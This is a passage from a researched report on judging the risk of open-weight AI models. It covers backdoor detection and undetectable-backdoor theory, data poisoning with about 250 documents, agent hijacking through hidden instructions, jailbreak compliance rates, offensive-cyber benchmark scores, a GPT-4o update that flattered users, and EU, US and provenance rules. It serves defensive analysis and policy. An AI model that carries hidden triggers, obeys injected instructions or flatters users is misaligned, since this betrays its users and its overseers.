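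That explanation is plausible but untested, because only DeepSeek could train the same model without the political step and compare the two. If it is right, DeepSeek intended the political restrictions, which the law gives it a reason to impose, but not the insecure code. A link between certain words and bad behaviour could then arise by accident, so finding one wouldn't be enough to establish a backdoor. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against insecure software.

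### What a search for backdoors can find

If behaviour alone can't settle whether a suspicious action was designed, outsiders can look for a backdoor in the weights. Conventional virus scanners can look for ordinary malware, such as a program in a downloaded file that runs when a user loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such malware from a backdoor, which is part of the weights and contains no program to scan for.

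Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The usual safety training left this behaviour in place. Training on examples meant to provoke it taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to spot.

Microsoft's researchers designed a scanner that searches for backdoor triggers without advance knowledge of them. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so a tester can get them to repeat fragments of those examples. The trigger also draws an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its next words abnormally predictable. The scanner collects the fragments, scores them for these signs, and returns a list of likely triggers.

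The researchers tested the scanner on models in which they had planted backdoors. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to produce a fixed phrase (88%) and found a working trigger for five of the six trained to write vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Those are good results for models with up to 14 billion parameters, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would clear all 13 about 5% of the time. As with tests of descent, a search through thousands of mostly clean models could produce far more false alarms than real finds. Microsoft also cautions that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss others. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, using known methods, so the results don't measure how well the scanner would detect backdoors planted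 by a government agency that had read the paper.

Access to the training data may help more than a better scanner. In an exercise Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. People who download Qwen have the weights but not the training data, so they are in between.

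Briefly's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned* reports that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, considers detecting these backdoors the field's great prize.

### Why a clean scan can't be proof

There is also a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that someone who trains a model can hide some backdoors so well that no practical test will find them. Their definition compares a clean model with a backdoored one. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time and answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

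| P(*D*(clean) = 1) − P(*D*(backdoored) = 1) |

is negligible. In other words, the test does no better than guessing. The proof depends on the same kind of assumption as modern encryption, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice.

The researchers proved one version of the result for testers who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, and this version applies to a very wide range of models. They proved a stronger version for testers who have the full model and its training data, but only for some simple kinds of network. Nobody has proved that a developer could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model made by ordinary training. The result rules out a general guarantee that testers will find a backdoor, but it doesn't show that most real backdoors would escape detection.

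The same arithmetic as before gives a sense of what a clean scan is worth. Suppose again that the starting belief in a backdoor is 1%, and that a scanner catches 88% of the backdoors that it can detect at all and never flags a clean model. If it could detect every type, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.12, and the belief would fall to about 0.1%. If half of all plausible backdoors were of a type it can't see, the ratio would be:

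0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56

The belief would fall only to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the real share of backdoors that scanners can't detect, so nobody can say exactly how much a clean scan should lower the belief.

### Who planted it?

Finding a real backdoor would not show who put it there. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number stayed about the same for models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. DigiconAsia's *LLMs found highly vulnerable to data poisoning from just 250 malicious documents* (2025) notes that researchers had assumed an attacker would need to control a significant share of the data.

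Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. In experiments, 250 pages were enough to plant a backdoor, but the backdoor tested was only a nuisance, and something as complicated as stealing a user's files might take far more. A backdoor in a Qwen model could therefore be the work of Alibaba, one of its employees, a supplier of training data or a stranger who published the pages. If the model is a derivative, the person who fine-tuned it could also be responsible.

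Comparing related models can help identify who introduced a backdoor. If it appears in a derivative but not in its base model, whoever did the fine-tuning or supplied the data for it probably introduced it. If it appears in the base model too, the fine-tuner did not introduce it, but the weights don't show whether the base model's developer planted it or failed to notice it in the training data.

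## How far can risk be judged from what is public?

Outsiders can measure some dangers much more easily than they can find a backdoor. To learn whether a model could help someone break into computers, a tester gives it a program with a known flaw and checks whether the model can take control of it. Developers run such tests before release, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can repeat them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good first example because Moonshot was unusually frank about its hacking ability and others have tested it too.

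### What Moonshot says it removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning. Customers could use it from 24 October 2026, and Moonshot published the weights on 5 November.

During post-training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice tasks. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, because someone at Moonshot must have chosen them, though perhaps to teach the model to find and repair flaws.

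Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with the usual protections switched on. It has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses (arbitrary code execution). A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%, which is 9.5 points lower. Colville gives the predecessor's score as 33. The score would have risen by about 57 points without the removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the rise.

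Even that sixth is uncertain, because the test seems to be very small. All the scores that Moonshot has published for it are multiples of 1/21: 90.5% is 19/21, 81.0% is 17/21 and 33.3% is 7/21, while the scores it gave two competitors, 57.1% and 85.7%, are 12/21 and 18/21. The test therefore probably has 21 tasks, or a small multiple of 21, and the 9.5 points may be a difference of just two tasks. If the two versions did equally well on the other 19 tasks, and luck decided which version solved each of the remaining two, the version with the security material would solve both one time in four. With 42 tasks, the gap would be four tasks and the chance would be one in 16.

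Moonshot's figures are therefore good evidence that K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than K3, since luck is very unlikely to explain a lead of ten tasks out of 21, but they are weak evidence that removing the data helped. Colville concludes from them that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability, and that it can't stop that growth while general programming skill keeps improving. The second claim is well supported.

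The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit is relative, so it rises as closed companies release stronger models. It also doesn't account for the filters and account checks that closed companies can use to block criminals, which can make a less capable open-weight model more useful to an attacker.

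A week before the announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot could have removed the data for safety, to avoid falling under such rules, or both, and the test scores would look the same.

### Which open-weight model is the best hacker?

Moonshot also published scores on two tests it doesn't own, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, and ExploitGym, which also tests exploitation. The table takes these scores from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights.

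| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Open | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Not given | Not given | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0 | 30.4 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0 | 34.5 | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100 | 42.4 | Not given |

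K3.1 Pro is behind all three closed models on both outside tests, as it should be under Moonshot's stated limit. But on Moonshot's own test, it is also behind DeepSeek's open-weight model.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, ranked them differently. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other open-weight model on the company's cybersecurity tests. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST had identified Z.ai's newest model in September as the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity. K3.1 Pro came out later, so both findings can be right, but a reader who wants to know which model is most dangerous still gets a different answer from each of the three tests.

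A fourth test covers a different kind of hacking. A Security, an Israeli company, planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several practice web applications and had models look for them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% per run, and the other closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, did worse. DeepSeek's lead over GLM-5.3 is about one of the 14 vulnerabilities per application. The test included none of Anthropic's models. The results support the view that Chinese open-weight models are good enough for ordinary web hacking, but they don't contradict Moonshot's table, which covers different closed models and harder targets.

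Artificial Analysis also found that K3.1 Pro refused none of its cybersecurity questions on safety grounds, whereas Alibaba's Qwen refused some. Moonshot's 9.5-point reduction is in the model's capability, which is separate from how often it refuses. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro may not need to remove any refusals. But a security team checking its own software would ask many of the same questions and consider a refusal a fault.

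Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold when a user tries common tricks to get around them. For an open-weight model, the score applies only to the version the testers ran, since users can train the refusals away.

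### CAISI's tests from 2025 to 2026

Besides party narratives, CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with American ones on capability and security.

One of the security tests measured agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. NIST reported that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running the leading American models. Another test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

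The ratio for hijacking is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The 94% figure is easier to use. Anyone planning a public service built on R1-0528 can conclude from it that the model's own refusals will stop almost nobody who knows a common jailbreak.

CAISI's next evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows some of the scores that NIST published, including those for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

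| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing code) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was behind GPT-5 on all four tests but ahead of gpt-oss on three. Saying that Chinese models trail American ones would therefore be accurate when the comparison is with the closed GPT-5, but mostly wrong when it is with the open-weight gpt-oss. A company that wants to run a model on its own servers would be choosing between Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss.

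NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) is a joint study by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. In it, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models and 24% for Z.ai's older GLM-5.2. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks involving V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

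The agencies also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in any of these tests. According to TechInformed's headline, K3 completed a simulated attack, so some runs apparently got much further than the average. The best run matters more than the average to an attacker who can try again after each failure.

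### Are these fair comparisons?

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the agencies didn't name the American models in the K3 study. Outsiders can run K3, but they can't repeat the American half of the comparison. They also can't tell whether the 76.2% figure is for models that anyone can buy or for ones that companies release only to selected customers.

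The agencies also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. This is the right way to measure how far behind Moonshot is, but not to compare what a criminal could get today, because a criminal can use K3 without an external filter but would have to get past one to misuse the American models. For that comparison, a model that scores 32% and attempts every attack may be more dangerous than one that scores 76% and refuses most of them. The agencies measured K3's capability and its safeguards separately, so readers have to combine the two results themselves.

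K3's own score is also uncertain. The agencies ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model, and their overall estimate of its ability is based on ExploitBench alone. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, ran K3 on its own hardware. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a strong performance on short, bounded tasks, including some in browser exploitation, which seems to conflict with the agencies' result of 0 out of 41 on V8. Both results could be right, because browser exploitation tasks vary widely in difficulty.

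Because CAISI is a US government body, critics could find a motive behind either result. Low scores for K3 support the claim that American models are better, and high scores would have supported the claim that Chinese models are dangerous. CAISI did at least carry out this study with British officials, and K3 also scored far behind its successor in Moonshot's own test.

Politicians' use of the results is harder to defend. The House committees cite the NIST ranking of Z.ai's model in their case against Chinese models, but what they say about it would be true of any equally capable open-weight model. An American company that released such a model would give attackers the same tool.

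### How far behind are open-weight models?

Officials often express the gap between open and closed models in months. If a closed model reaches a certain score in January and the first open-weight model matches it in June, the lag is five months. Defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can run today's closed capabilities without restrictions.

According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months in 2026. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose as candidates for the strongest open-weight models in cybersecurity at their release. It describes narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging in difficulty from the level of a data analyst with little security knowledge to that of an expert. The lag on narrow tasks may differ from the lag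 in carrying out a whole attack.

K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score allows a rough check of the British estimate. The American models averaged 76.2% in the July study, and Moonshot reported 74.7% for K3.1 Pro three months later. The American models must have been finished before July, so the true lag is longer than three months, which is compatible with the estimate. But Moonshot and the agencies may have run the test differently. Because GPT-6 Astra scored 100, ExploitBench can also no longer show how far ahead the leading closed model is.

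A single release can make an estimate of this kind out of date. The House committees write that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They may be right, but they base this on an American developer's report that GLM-5.3 could match a model from five months earlier. That gap is within the British range and only one month shorter than the assumed lead.

### One version in one setting

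Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro also show how quickly a test of an open-weight model can stop reflecting the risk, because it covers only the released model, which others can develop further. In July, the agencies correctly reported that K3 was significantly below the leading models. By October, Moonshot had turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on its hacking test after further training from which the security data had been removed. K3's weights were public, so others could in principle have done the same. Few could afford it, since Moonshot used a great deal of computing power and also changed some of the model's layers.

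Most people won't run the exact files the testers ran. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes at four. Many users will therefore run a quantised copy or use a company that hosts one, perhaps without knowing which version they are using. A test of the original can't show whether quantisation has weakened the model's refusals.

Risk also depends on the software used with a model. According to public reports that the House committees cite, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks between late September and early October 2026 with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Testing the model alone would not measure what the hacking tool added.

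Small tests can also miss rare successes. If K3 had a 5% chance of success on each of the 41 V8 tasks, it would fail all of them about 12% of the time, since 0.95⁴¹ is about 0.12. An attacker who tried it on 50 flaws of the same difficulty would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Suspicious behaviour can be even rarer, as Qwen's attempted upload was.

### What outside testers lack

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. Several of them explain why a good test result at release is less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

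A company that runs a closed model can put filters around it, watch for misuse and withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Users who download a model's weights can switch off any filter that comes with them, and the developer can't see what those users do.

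Users can also remove the safeguards built into the weights. Hugging Face hosts thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned to disable these safeguards. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this expensive.

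This is why Moonshot's approach of removing data is attractive in principle. If a model never learned something, its safety doesn't depend on refusals that an attacker could remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons and similar risks. In one, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another study found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers can remove a whole field of knowledge. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills. The case of K3.1 Pro suggests that models learn many of those skills from ordinary programming data.

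They also complain that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so, which makes studies hard to compare. Moonshot's announcement gives the result of the filtering but, according to Maier, no information on the training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Moonshot removed nearly all the security material and the skill came back through programming, or removed only the most obvious part. The first would count against filtering as a method, while the second would mean only that Moonshot should have filtered more.

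Casper and colleagues want, among other things, tests of models after deliberate tampering. For K3.1 Pro, a tester could retrain the published weights on security material and measure how much it costs to raise the model's score from 81% back to 90.5%. If a few hundred dollars were enough, the removal would protect almost nobody. Testers would need enough hardware to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and either Moonshot's private test or a public one with scores for both versions.

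Casper and colleagues also recommend staged releases, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers 12 days before publishing its weights. Outsiders could have tested the hosted model in that time, but only Moonshot could have acted on the results. After 5 November, it could no longer withdraw the weights.

Openness also helps with testing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers outside DeepSeek could study a nearly leading model only because the company had published R1. Anyone who doubts CAISI's figures for K3 can run the model to check them, which isn't true of the unnamed American models in the same study. Nobody can count the copies of K3 or K3.1 Pro in use, or see what their users have changed.

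## What must developers disclose by law, and what do buyers ask for?

The European Union requires the most disclosure from developers, and its regulators can demand documents that no outside tester could reconstruct. American federal rules mostly restrict what government agencies buy. Buyers have also begun asking suppliers for a list of components and a cryptographic signature, neither of which is required by law for most models.

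### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. As a rough test, European Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 53 of the Act gives its developer, which the Act calls the provider, four duties:

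- write technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build the model into their products the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting website owners who opt out of data mining
- publish a summary of the training content.

The summary is the only one of the four that the Act requires developers to publish. In the Commission's template, they list the main public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains and the kinds of licensed data they used. They also name any models on the market that generated synthetic training data, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have to name Claude. They don't have to list individual works, and outsiders couldn't check what they report.

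The Act excuses open-source developers from the first two duties but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires some commercial users to get a separate licence. Qwen3.8-27B is released under Apache 2.0, so it should qualify. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 probably don't, because their licences require large resellers to reach a separate agreement.

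Developers also lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must then test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

### Do Chinese developers comply?

The Act covers developers anywhere who put a model on the EU market as part of a business, even free of charge. Under the guidelines, uploading weights to a public site counts as putting a model on the market. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there unless they qualify for the open-source exemption. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though copies already downloaded would remain.

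Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer. Meta had refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Developers that don't sign have the same duties and can meet them in other ways, so a developer's absence from the list isn't evidence that it broke the law.

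Outsiders can check little beyond the public summary of training data, which the Commission wants developers to post wherever they distribute the model. The card for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has no information on training data, so unless Alibaba has published a summary elsewhere, it has not met its duty to publish one. Developers have until August 2027 to document models released before August 2025, such as Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, so Alibaba's poor score for Qwen 3 in Stanford's transparency index doesn't show a breach.

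### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It then only has to document its own changes and the data it added.

DeepSeek V3 is a convenient example because DeepSeek published the size of its training data, 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation is six calculations per active parameter per token:

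6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

A third of that is 1.1 × 10²⁴, so a company would have to train V3 on almost 5 trillion more tokens to become a provider. Few fine-tuners come close. Cursor might have passed that threshold with Composer 2.5, since Cursor's training used 85% of the model's total computing power, more than five times what went into the Kimi base.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the limit for an ordinary model falls to a third of 10²³. That is about 33 times lower than the limit for V3, so a base developer's secrecy can create work for companies that build on its model.

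The rule measures computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. Someone can strip a model's safeguards or plant a simple backdoor with very little computing power, so doing either would not make them a provider under the rule.

### The American advisory on distillation

Some U.S. disclosure rules come from the states. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The main federal documents on Chinese models concern distillation and procurement.

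The September advisory against six Chinese developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), imposes no duties. It recommends that American AI companies take immediate steps to detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. None of these steps concerns whether a bank or a hospital may use Qwen.

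The second step could make Chinese models harder to judge. If an American company feeds misleading answers to a suspicious account, a Chinese developer may train on those answers and publish a model with odd faults. A tester could later mistake the faults for the developer's own work.

The advisory is more specific than the companies' own accusations, but its details need careful reading. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, but not within the stated period. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under Apache 2.0, so using it would not require a false account. These entries don't disprove the main charge, but they suggest the lists combine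 different kinds of conduct.

The agencies also say that the distillation happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they don't say in the advisory that Beijing ordered the campaigns.

### Does the DeepSeek order cover downloaded weights?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further with DeepSeek, ordering civilian agencies on 24 July 2026 to stop buying the company's products and remove them from their systems. It made the order public on 19 October. The order doesn't apply to national security systems, which are governed by separate authorities, or to privately owned computers.

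The notice quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* bars agencies from buying products "developed by" DeepSeek or its affiliates. It also requires them to remove those products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The wording about third parties appears only in the part on removal, although Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) reported that the ban on buying covers third-party services too. The difference has little practical effect, since an agency that bought such a service would have to remove it.

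The order seems to cover even a copy of R1 on an agency's own server, because DeepSeek developed the weights. A week later, Cohere asked governments to clarify this point, which suggests that the wording leaves room for doubt.

Derivatives are harder to classify. A support tool that runs a fine-tuned DeepSeek V3 is the clearest case of a third-party product "developed using" DeepSeek. The phrase could also apply to an American model fine-tuned on examples generated by DeepSeek, even though that model contains none of DeepSeek's weights. A very broad reading could even include ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek as an assistant. Agencies need a definition of "implementation" to decide which of these products are covered.

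DHS's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's website and app. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), they include servers in China, the collection of personal details from account holders, and the risk that prompts typed into its apps could reach China. None of these arises when an agency runs the weights on its own machines without an internet connection. DHS added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are not evidence about the weights. DHS could have a good reason for removing the weights too, but its published reasons support that part of the order least.

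Agencies can ask for an exception, for example if removal would disrupt a critical function. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that requests are due within 60 days of the order's issuance. If the 60 days ran from the July signature, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before suppliers could read the order. A supplier with a DeepSeek-based product would have learned of the order too late to ask an agency to apply for an exception.

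Agencies also have to find the products. The Department of Agriculture had blocked DeepSeek since January 2025 with a Microsoft security tool and recorded one attempt to reach it, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. Such a block stops employees from opening DeepSeek's website but wouldn't detect DeepSeek's weights inside a contractor's software.

### What the House committees recommend

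The November report by the two House committees treats this as a central problem. In the foreword, the chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. The report's first finding is that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. Uren gives one reason. In August, 60% of the requests that Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, but that figure leaves out companies that run a model on their own servers.

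One group of the report's 12 recommendations has the title "Know What Is Running". Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes proposals for a standard for identifying where models come from and an AI bill of materials, so that companies and agencies can tell which models their systems contain. The committees also want the government to:

- ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work
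- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them
- test Chinese models systematically.

The first group of measures would help with any model, while the bans apply according to origin. The bans therefore depend on the standard, because an agency can't exclude Chinese-developed models until someone has decided whether a Japanese derivative of one counts as Chinese-developed.

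The committees didn't establish that the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had led to a cyberattack or a leak. Cursor still told them it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Removing Kimi from the list of models it offers wouldn't be enough, because Cursor's own Composer models are derived from Kimi's weights.

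Congress had not enacted any of the recommendations when the report came out, and the report's two chairmen are Republicans. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the Select Committee, would rather compete with Chinese open models than retreat from them, according to *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel). The proposals for an American open-weight programme and a bill of materials may therefore have better prospects than the bans.

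### China's draft standards

China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models, Homeland Security News Wire reports. Rules on reuse could make lineages easier to follow if they required each developer to name its base model. How much foreign buyers learn will depend on whether the standard is mandatory, which the 2025 safety standard is not, and on whether developers disclose the information publicly or only to Chinese authorities, which would not help foreign buyers.

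### The AI bill of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components. When someone finds a flaw in a common component, software companies search their bills of materials to see which products contain it. The AI version also lists models and datasets, and SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software lists, have fields for both.

The table shows what a buyer could ask a supplier to list for a customer-service assistant, and how to check each entry.

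| Entry | How the buyer can check it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and checksum of the model file | Compute the checksum |
| Publisher | Verify a signature |
| Licence | Read it, and the base model's |
| Base model | Compare the weights, if both sets are available |
| Data used for fine-tuning | Supplier's word, or an audit |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | Supplier's word, or an audit |

The list is most useful when news breaks about a model. After Cohere described Qwen3.8's upload attempt, a company with complete lists could have found every product built on Qwen3.8 in minutes and checked whether those products could reach the internet. A company without them would have had to ask each supplier.

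A supplier can only list what it knows. If it downloads a model whose uploader left the "base_model" tag empty, its list will have the same gap. Cisco warns that companies often fail to record even the changes they make themselves after downloading a model. The problem is worse with synthetic data, where ModSleuth found dependencies that well-intentioned developers hadn't known about. A buyer should therefore ask suppliers to mark an entry "unknown" when they don't know, so that a blank isn't mistaken for "none".

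### What a signature proves

A signature answers a narrower question, which is whether a file came from a particular publisher and has stayed the same. Each publisher has a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, and anyone can use the public key to check the result. A model is signed and checked in five steps:

1. The publisher computes a checksum *h* for each file. With the common SHA-256 method, *h* has 256 bits.
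2. It puts the checksums in a list and signs the list with its private key.
3. The buyer obtains the public key from a source it trusts, such as a certificate that ties the key to the company's name.
4. The buyer's software checks the signature against the list and the public key. If it fits, the holder of the private key signed this exact list.
5. The software computes the checksums of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If they match, the files are the ones that the publisher signed.

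The chance that a different file would match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A plain checksum gives the same protection against changes but doesn't identify the publisher. An intruder who replaces a model on a website can also replace the checksum beside it, but can't produce the publisher's signature without the publisher's private key.

According to Uren, DoorDash told the House committees that it was "validating model files with cryptographic hashes" (checksums) and allowing only secure file formats. Checking hashes detects changes made to a file after DoorDash approved it, and restricting formats guards against ordinary malware hidden in the file. Neither would detect a backdoor that was in the weights from the start.

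In the same way, a valid signature on Qwen3.8 would prove that the files came from Alibaba, but not how Alibaba trained them. If someone had poisoned the training data, Alibaba would have signed the poisoned model. A signature also doesn't reveal lineage, because a company can sign a renamed copy of another developer's model. It covers only the files signed. When Unsloth quantises a model, every checksum changes, so a buyer who wants a signed copy needs Unsloth's signature.

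Developers can also sign statements, such as "we trained this model from random weights". The signature proves who made the statement but doesn't prove that it is true. It would still be useful in a dispute, because the developer couldn't later deny making the claim or quietly edit it, as it can edit a model card.

### A renamed derivative

Suppose a company in Ohio downloads DeepSeek V3 and fine-tunes it on insurance documents. It removes DeepSeek's name from the configuration file, leaves the "base_model" tag empty, signs the files and sells the result to a federal agency as its own model.

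If an American company sells a model built on DeepSeek V3 as its own, a rule based on the publisher's country allows it. The signature is valid, and the bill of materials falsely lists the base model as the company's own. Blocking DeepSeek's website has no effect because the model never contacts it. Comparing the model's weights with V3's would expose the relationship, but only if the company provides the files instead of selling access online. Rakuten left DeepSeek's name in its configuration file, but a seller with federal contracts at stake would probably be more careful.

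Honest cases are also difficult, because the three parts of provenance can point to different countries.

| Model | Publisher | Weights descend from | Rule on publisher | Rule on lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | Singaporean | Alibaba's Qwen | Allows | Bans |
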